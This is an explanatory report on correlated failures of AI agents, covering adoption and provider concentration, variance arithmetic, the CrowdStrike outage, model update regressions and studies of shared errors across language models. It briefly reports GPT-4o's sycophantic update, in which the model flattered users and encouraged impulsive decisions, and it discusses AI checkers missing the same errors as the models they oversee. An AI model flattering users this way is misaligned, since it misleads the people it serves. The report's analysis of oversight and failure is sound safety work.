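# Correlated failures of AI agents in finance, infrastructure and software

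## What correlated failure means and how it is measured

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a trading interface. When one agent fails, it usually harms only whoever runs it. Failures are correlated when many agents fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. This is now a practical concern because many organisations run agents on the same few models, in shared data centres and with the same tools, so a fault that would be minor if it affected one organisation could affect all of them at once.

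An agent differs from a chatbot in that it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the result and repeats these steps. A layer of software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, and these approval checkpoints largely determine how far an agent can go wrong before anyone looks.

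An agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and have write access to a computer, meaning it can change things there as well as read them. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms that businesses use to automate workflows, twelve were chat applications with extensive tools, and five operated a browser or a whole device. Browser agents can run in the background, start when an event triggers them, and carry out transactions directly. An ordinary commercial agent may therefore already have permission to edit a company's code, alter its records or spend its money.

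### How widely organisations use agents, and whose models they run

Surveys of firms give only a rough idea of how many agents are in use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey described agents as systems that autonomously plan and execute several steps of a workflow, which is close to the definition above. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as "scaling", more than 600 of them held C-level posts, and their answers don't show how many agents a firm runs.

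Agent use within these firms is still limited. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures by function. Of all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. This ordering matters a good deal for the risk of catastrophe, since most of these agents work in offices and code repositories and few run physical equipment.

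The US Census Bureau asks a much larger sample of businesses about AI of any kind, so its figures are a rough ceiling on the share of firms with agents. The share of employer businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the official series. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December to early May, which is consistent with this series. Older figures from the same survey are far lower, mostly because the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) sets out the question wordings and splits the answers by firm size. Among firms with 250 or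 more employees, the average over the six surveys to early October was 40.7%.

Counting firms understates how much of the economy AI has reached, because most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a Census supplement, which had a response rate of around 10%. It found that about 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. These surveys don't give a single adoption rate for 2026, but it is clear enough that adoption is rising and that large firms are ahead.

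Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* puts the same three companies' combined share of worldwide language-model revenue at 72.5% in the first quarter of 2026, with Anthropic at 31.4%, OpenAI at 29.0% and Google at 12.1%.

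Many large customers buy from more than one of them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives of very large companies and found that 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Those shares total 122%, so at least 22% of the companies must use both. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which OpenAI's share was around 85% and Anthropic's was near 55%, which implies an overlap of at least 40%. A second supplier gives a company a fallback when the first goes down, but it helps much less if the two suppliers' models make the same mistakes. A company that runs both all the time is also exposed to the faults of both.

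### Three routes to joint failure

Agents can fail together through a common cause, contagion or a synchronised response. These routes are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ, even though real incidents often mix them.

A common cause is a single fault in something shared that makes many systems fail at once. For agents, the shared thing may be a model, an update, a data centre or a software package. Sometimes the result is an outage, which people notice within minutes because the agents stop. A shared blind spot is harder to notice because the agents keep working while they all make the same mistake, and if another copy of the model checks their output, it may well approve it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models that are vulnerable to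 the same inputs.

Contagion is a failure that passes from one system to another. It can spread through messages, data or dependence on another system's output. Reid and colleagues describe "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent's erratic output intensifies as it spreads through a network, and a related "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Contagion does not require the agents to be similar, but similarity presumably makes it easier, because a message that misleads one copy of a model has a good chance of misleading the next.

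In a synchronised response, many systems react to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, and the combined effect is harmful even though each one works as designed. For example, if navigation apps all send drivers down the same side road to avoid a traffic jam, that road will become congested too. Each app gave sensible advice, so no test of a single app would have found the problem.

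Any of these can start a cascade, a chain in which each failure raises the load or the risk on other systems until they fail too. Responsibility also becomes hard to assign. An organisation can change suppliers or disconnect its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that once agents interact across organisational boundaries, some failures arise beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

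### The arithmetic of correlation

Suppose *n* agents are running and each fails with probability *p* in a given period, such as a day. The correlation ρ (rho) between two agents measures how much their failures tend to coincide. At ρ = 0 the two fail independently, and at ρ = 1 they always fail together.

The expected number of failures is *np* whatever the correlation, because averages add up regardless of how the parts are related. Variances do not. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* individual variances, each equal to *p*(1 − *p*), plus one covariance for every ordered pair of agents. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, and each contributes ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Collecting terms gives

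variance of the number of failures = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The bracketed term equals 1 when failures are independent. When ρ is positive, the term grows with the size of the fleet, so even a small correlation matters in a large fleet.

The same formula yields an effective number of independent agents: how many fully independent agents would show the same spread in the share that fails. For *m* independent agents the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. For the real fleet it is the variance above divided by *n*². Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

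effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For positive ρ, the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the fleet. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 10. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one village, whose answers resemble each other.

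With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.01, the mean is 10 failures a day with or without correlation. The standard deviation is 3.1 if the agents are independent and 31.6 if ρ = 0.1. Calculating the chance of a really bad day also requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and a common choice is the beta-binomial model. In this model, the failure probability varies from day to day. On most days conditions are easy and *p* is close to zero, but on a few days something makes the task hard for every agent. In a cruder model with the same mean and correlation, a shared fault takes down every agent on about one day in a thousand, and on all other days they fail independently at a rate of 0.9%.

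| 1,000 agents, each failing on 1% of days | Independent (ρ = 0) | Beta-binomial (ρ = 0.1) | Shared total fault (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 0.004% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least 100 fail | practically zero | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Average number failing on such a day | – | about 166 | 1,000 |

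Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes days with very many failures more likely. If agents fail independently, the chance that 100 or more fail on the same day is less than 10⁻⁶⁰. In the beta-binomial case, this happens about once in 38 days, and those days account for more than 40% of all failures.

The row for quiet days may matter most in practice. Under the beta-binomial model, nearly two days in three pass without a failure, which almost never happens in an independent fleet of this size. Someone who watched both fleets for a week or two would probably conclude that the correlated one was more reliable. Testing one agent at a time allows a firm to estimate *p* but not ρ.

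The two right-hand columns have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, but one describes a fairly regular loss of a sixth of the fleet and the other a rare loss of all of it. Estimates of ρ are useful, but they cannot on their own show whether a total failure is possible, because ρ measures how pairs of agents fail together and the size of the worst day depends on how whole groups do.

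Correlation also makes redundancy, the usual engineering remedy for unreliable parts, less effective. Suppose one agent does a job and a second checks it, and each fails with probability *p* = 0.01. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 jobs. At ρ = 0.1, the probability that both fail is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.00109, or about once in 900 jobs, which is eleven times as often. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out the general case for classifiers, simple models that sort inputs into two classes. If a model errs on some input with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on separate data all err on it with probability *q*ᵏ, which shrinks rapidly as *k* grows.

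Models trained on the same data lose some or all of that protection, depending on the source of the error. If an error comes from chance in the training procedure, a second training run on the same data may well get the answer right. Other errors occur because the data contain no example of the relevant kind of case. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a rare group of qualified people is missing from a shared training sample, so every model may reject the same qualified person. In their worst-case construction, only more data reduces this risk. Their theorems are about classifiers and do not carry over directly to agents, but they suggest that copies of one model used to check each other may miss the same errors.

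The ρ of 0.1 in the example is illustrative. The value for real fleets is harder to establish, but provider shares allow a rough estimate. The variance formula still holds if ρ differs from pair to pair, as long as the average over all pairs is used. Based on Counterpoint Research's revenue shares, the probability that two randomly chosen dollars of model revenue went to the same provider was about 0.21. If agents were spread in the same way, and agents on the same provider had a correlation of 0.5 while all others had none, the average would be near 0.1. The 0.5 is invented, revenue is a poor proxy for numbers of agents, and experiments on shared mistakes cast doubt on the assumption that different providers' models fail independently. Still, the estimate suggests that a market with three dominant suppliers could plausibly reach a correlation of 0.1, at which a thousand agents count as ten.

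### Where the monoculture argument comes from

Concern about correlated failure predates language models. A monoculture is a population that shares the same model, software or supplier, and therefore the same weaknesses. The term comes from farming, where it describes land planted with a single crop variety. The first well-known example in computing was the Morris worm of 1988, an early self-spreading program that could infect only machines running the Berkeley version of Unix. The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote a year later that it had infected a couple of thousand computers, and that it would have disabled all fifty thousand on the network if they had all run that system.

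*CyberInsecurity* (Geer et al., 2003) applied this argument to market structure. Most of the world's desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows, so most had the same security holes, and one attack could reach them all. There was, and still is, a reasonable case for standardising, because a single widely used product is cheaper to make and maintain, and with so many users someone finds its bugs sooner. In terms of the formula, standardising may lower *p* while raising ρ. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad day does compared with a hundred ordinary ones. In the beta-binomial example, halving *p* at the same correlation roughly halves the chance of losing 100 agents, to a little over 1%, but a fleet of less reliable agents that failed independently would have almost no such risk.

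In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan extended the argument from software to decisions. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human judges or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's judges. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there are cases where each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two firms together make worse hires than if both had kept their own judges, even without a malfunction or attack. Since each firm still does better by choosing the algorithm, there is reason to doubt that competition between buyers will remove the monoculture.

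In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked for the effect in data and proposed a measure of "outcome homogenization", which compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. Cohen and colleagues read that work as supporting the hypothesis that shared components, such as a common pre-trained model, lead separate systems to exclude the same people. The work still focused on harm to individuals, such as a person whom every bank or employer turns down.

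The use of AI agents widened the concern from people whom every system rejects to systems that act and depend on one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the risks of networks of agents. Reid and colleagues studied these risks the same year for agents within a single organisation. They identified failures and analysed their likelihood, but did not assess severity because it depends on what a given agent is doing and for whom.

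### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of the disagreement about correlated failure is about severity. Below, "catastrophe" means mass deaths, or tens of millions of people losing essential services for weeks or longer. Essential services include electricity, water, medical care and payments.

The threshold is deliberately high. An outage that stops millions of office workers for an afternoon doesn't meet it, because the outage is too short and the lost service isn't essential enough. A market crash doesn't meet it either unless it goes on to cut people off from something they need to live. Both can still be very expensive. The threshold also separates how many agents fail together from how much harm follows. If a thousand identical agents all stop drafting reports on the same morning, their failures have a correlation of 1 but cause only inconvenience. A much smaller number of agents with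 authority over a power grid could cause far more harm, depending on how quickly people notice the failure and whether they can still do the work by hand.

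## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and shops. The outage did not involve AI agents, but it is the best-measured recent example of a common cause hitting many sectors at once, because CrowdStrike published a detailed account of the fault and several outside organisations estimated the damage.

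### How one file crashed the computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a company's computers for signs of an attack. The sensor, the component that runs on each computer, receives new versions of its own software and also small data files, called channel files, with rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a single channel file, number 291, which was separate from Falcon's machine-learning models.

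The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one.

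On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, and one of them did require the sensor to check the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It picked up a value from memory past the end of the list, treated it as an address and tried to read from that address, which was invalid. When an ordinary program tries to read from an invalid address, Windows closes the program. But part of Falcon runs as a driver inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error crashes the whole computer.

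Restarting an affected computer didn't help. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in start-up so that it is running before any malicious program starts. The faulty file was already on the disk, so the sensor loaded it again and the computer crashed again, often before it could download a corrected file. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems got stuck in this loop. GeekWire reported at the time that to break the loop, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which leaves out most drivers, and delete the file.

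### Why testing and staged release did not stop it

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, but its automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that checks each new rule before release, passed the July rules because it compared them with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and not with the 20 values that the sensor supplied. CrowdStrike's staff were also reassured by four earlier rules of the same type that had worked well. None of those rules used the 21st field, so they had not tested it.

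Suppliers usually guard against faults that slip through testing by releasing updates in stages. They send an update to a small group first, often called the canary group, and send it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike did this with new versions of the sensor, which went first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these safeguards covered only the sensor software. Channel files went out to everyone at once, so even customers who had stayed on an older version received the faulty file if that version dated from February or later.

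CrowdStrike had not released channel files in stages because attackers change their methods quickly, and a detection rule that spends a week in testing leaves customers exposed for that week. But an hour's trial of this update on a few thousand machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because a computer crashed as soon as the sensor handled its next named-pipe notification. If the first group had contained 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and the release had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing channel files in stages, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

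Staged release keeps a faulty update from reaching the whole fleet at once, but it doesn't make a faulty update less likely. This works only if the fault appears during the waiting period, in a group that resembles the remaining users, and in something the supplier measures.

### Scale, cost and recovery

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread despite that small share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 corporate customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Claims Journal's *Billions in Damages From CrowdStrike Outage to Go Uninsured* (2024).

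Airlines cancelled or delayed tens of thousands of flights, some television broadcasters went off air, and the outage disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024). According to the American Hospital Association (2024), some hospitals noticed little or nothing on the day of the outage, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Some local emergency call centres were also down, which affected hospitals indirectly.

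The most detailed loss estimate comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), which covers direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against outages and published the figure within five days, so it is best read as a rough one. The breakdown by sector is more informative than the total:

| Fortune 500 sector | Estimated direct loss |
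|---|---|
| Healthcare | $1.94 billion |
| Banking | $1.15 billion |
| Airlines (six companies) | about $860 million |
| Manufacturing (130 companies) | $36 million |

The outage affected only a quarter of the Fortune 500, but that included all six airlines and about three quarters of the health and banking companies. Manufacturers, the largest group by revenue, lost almost nothing. A supplier with a modest share of the whole economy can supply nearly all of one sector, and its share of that sector matters more to people who need a flight or a hospital on the day of an outage.

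Delta Air Lines put its own cost at $500 million, according to Gorelick (2024). If that is right, either Delta accounted for more than half of the airlines' losses or Parametrix's figure for airlines is too low. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because many companies have deductibles and low policy limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, gave a preliminary estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses under standalone cyber policies worldwide.

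CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that it took until 24 July for the number of Windows sensors online to exceed 97% of the number a week earlier. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use on 24 July must have been lower than 97%.

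To measure the disruption in hospitals, researchers led by a team at the University of California San Diego scanned hospital systems over the internet before, during and after the outage. They found disruptions at more than 750 American hospitals, and nearly one in five of the outages affected systems used directly in patient care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. CrowdStrike called the work "junk science", objecting that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran its software and that Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage at around the same time. These are fair objections to attributing every outage to CrowdStrike, but the timing makes it likely that many of them were connected. The scans could not show whether any patients were harmed.

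The outage fell far short of a catastrophe as defined in this report. The disruption to hospitals and emergency lines was serious but patchy, and most of CrowdStrike's customers were working again within days.

### What limited the damage

The fault was easy to find because millions of computers crashed within minutes of receiving the same file, and the crash records pointed to CrowdStrike's driver. Engineers identified the cause and published a remedy the same day. It needed no new software, and any technician with access to an affected computer could apply it.

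The repair was laborious, however. If each machine took ten minutes, repairing 8.5 million by hand would take about 1.4 million hours. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked with CrowdStrike on a faster method for machines in its cloud. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud systems. Meanwhile, many organisations carried on without the computers. Hospitals, for example, switched to the procedures they keep for computer outages.

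The file had no effect on Macs or Linux computers, and Windows computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes never received it. The release began shortly after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney. Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike* quotes one commentator who gave this timing as one reason for the relatively low losses, since the initial outage came during waking hours in places such as Australia, where its effects were more acute. If the same file had gone out during the American working day, more office computers would have been online to receive it.

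### When an AI provider changes a shared model

An AI provider can in some ways recover from a bad update more easily than CrowdStrike could. It runs the model in data centres that it or a partner controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The provider can therefore change the model or restore the old one for all customers without anyone installing anything or visiting millions of crashed computers. But a fault may be hard to notice, because an agent built on a slightly worse model keeps editing code or sending payments, and restoring the old model does not undo that work.

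OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, passed a staged test but made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

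Staged release can miss a fault introduced in training if the trial relies on the same measure as the training. OpenAI judged its trials of new versions partly by how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it had trained this version partly on a signal based on the same clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the update probably encouraged flattery and the trial then counted the flattery as a success. A longer trial with the same measure might well have given the same result.

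Faults in the systems that run a model can be even harder to spot. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The first appeared on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this far more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

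Like CrowdStrike's 21st field, the third bug was a hidden fault that a later change exposed. To choose the next word, Claude's software used a shortcut that quickly finds the most probable candidates. Under certain conditions the shortcut gave completely wrong results, but a December 2024 workaround for a different problem had hidden this. In late August engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause of that problem.

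CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes, while Anthropic took a month to fix the routing bug, until 4 September. Anthropic tests changes on small canary groups, but its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine.

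An update that crashes every machine is obvious from the first few machines, but a small loss of quality is much harder to detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of test tasks and a faulty update lowers this to 67%. If each version is tested on a different set of 500 tasks, chance alone makes the gap between their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, almost as large as the real drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 3,800 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

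A loss of about this size went undetected in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on 4 March and on 26 March introduced a bug in how the agent stored earlier work. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the code worse. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's tests were too narrow to catch the resulting 3% drop in quality, and its staff were using different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo, who independently audited 6,852 session files, found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic removed the last of the three faults on 20 April and promised longer trials and more gradual releases.

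These faults affected some users much more than others. In the 2025 case, about 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong server, and Anthropic's system tended to send their later requests to the same server, so some users had far more misdirected requests than the average. Customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud were far less exposed, as at most 0.18% of requests were misdirected, and through Google's cloud the share was below 0.0004%. The 2026 faults also did not affect customers who used Anthropic's API directly. A second route to the same model can therefore protect a customer against faults in how a provider runs it, but not against a flaw in the model itself.

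## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies helps prevent errors only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one of the largest comparisons, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard hosted by the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being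 right.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so when both models in a pair are wrong, they would choose the same option a third of the time at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers the random rate to about 13%, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would at random.

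Shared origins are an obvious explanation for some of this agreement. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently a version of the other that can also read images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But the figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between those two. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

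Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the factors associated with shared errors. On Hugging Face, a shared company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared base architecture (the underlying design of the network) with 7.6 points more. On Helm, which lacked consistent architecture data, a shared company was associated with only 2.2 points more. Accuracy mattered more there. Two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two average models, based on the regression's coefficients. This held after controlling for company, so buying the best model from each of two companies may give less diversity than one would expect from using different companies.

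In a third test, closer to office work, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the combinations. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Every employer was filling the same job, and some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for it, so shared errors account for only part of the gap.

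### A measure that adjusts for chance

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't take into account how often both models are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that does, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

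Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If the models have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, it is

expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a confident answer counts for more than a near tie.

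Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49 questions and share a wrong answer on 3, so expected agreement is 0.52. If they are instead both right on 62 and share a wrong answer on 14, observed agreement is 0.76 and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their question sets, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. The trend was steeper among models that had received instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before this stage, a Falcon model had CAPA values of 0.04 and 0.02 with two comparable models from other companies, while the tuned versions had values of 0.17 and 0.16. Developers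 may be using similar data for this stage, but a handful of models is too few to establish that.

More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures. Suppose two models each fail on 30% of tasks with a correlation of 0.2, and two better models each fail on 10% with a correlation of 0.5. The weaker pair fails together on 13% of tasks and the better pair on 5.5%, so the better pair is safer overall. But its second model is a poorer check on the first, because it misses 55% of the first one's errors, compared with 44% in the weaker pair.

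### Forecasts, estimates and writing

Multiple-choice tests leave little room for different kinds of mistake. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested forecasting instead, asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82.

The models were forecasting events that had already happened, and some outcomes were probably in their training data. Spiro flagged the questions on which all three models were very confident and right, about 27% of the total. On the remaining 414 questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as on the full set. This filter misses any question where the outcome had leaked to only one or two of the models.

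A bigger problem is that Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models are compared with the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. If 40% of events happened and the models gave unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.79. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether the models reason alike. A better sign of shared bias is that all three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

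Numerical estimates avoid this problem because a model can be too high or too low by any amount. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 small models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families. Averaging the answers of all 15 models didn't reduce their bias in the main analysis, but would have reduced it by a factor of 3.9 if their errors had been independent. Errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because every model that answered correctly would count as wrong. But the key looked doubtful for only 5.5% of questions, and removing those changed the models'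 average error by about 5%.

The same study found that repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's usual error on the question. Averaging many answers from the same model therefore removes the random variation but leaves the usual error.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether a buyer could predict joint errors from how models write. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a file compressor. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. With *C* for compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

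distance = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Two texts that compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes of each text and used the result to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

They compared these distances with the models' errors on ten sets of test questions. On all ten, pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers, after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was weak, at −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and accounted for around 5% of the variation in ranks. Still, average chance-adjusted agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 in the group of pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 in the group that wrote least alike. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost none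 of the overlap in errors. A company choosing a second model could run this test cheaply, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Even unrelated models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. CAPA doesn't account for this, because it calculates expected agreement from each model's average accuracy and treats every question as equally difficult.

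*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) analyzed data on 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA, a chance-adjusted measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, was 0.498. Zinner then adjusted for each question's difficulty and for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The median remaining correlation was −0.018, practically zero. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models of different families.

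Zinner's work would be weak evidence on its own. It appeared without peer review on Future Shock, a small research site, and lists "Beacon Bot" as a co-author. Only about 4% of the possible pairs shared enough questions to be included, and outsiders can't rerun the whole analysis from the public data.

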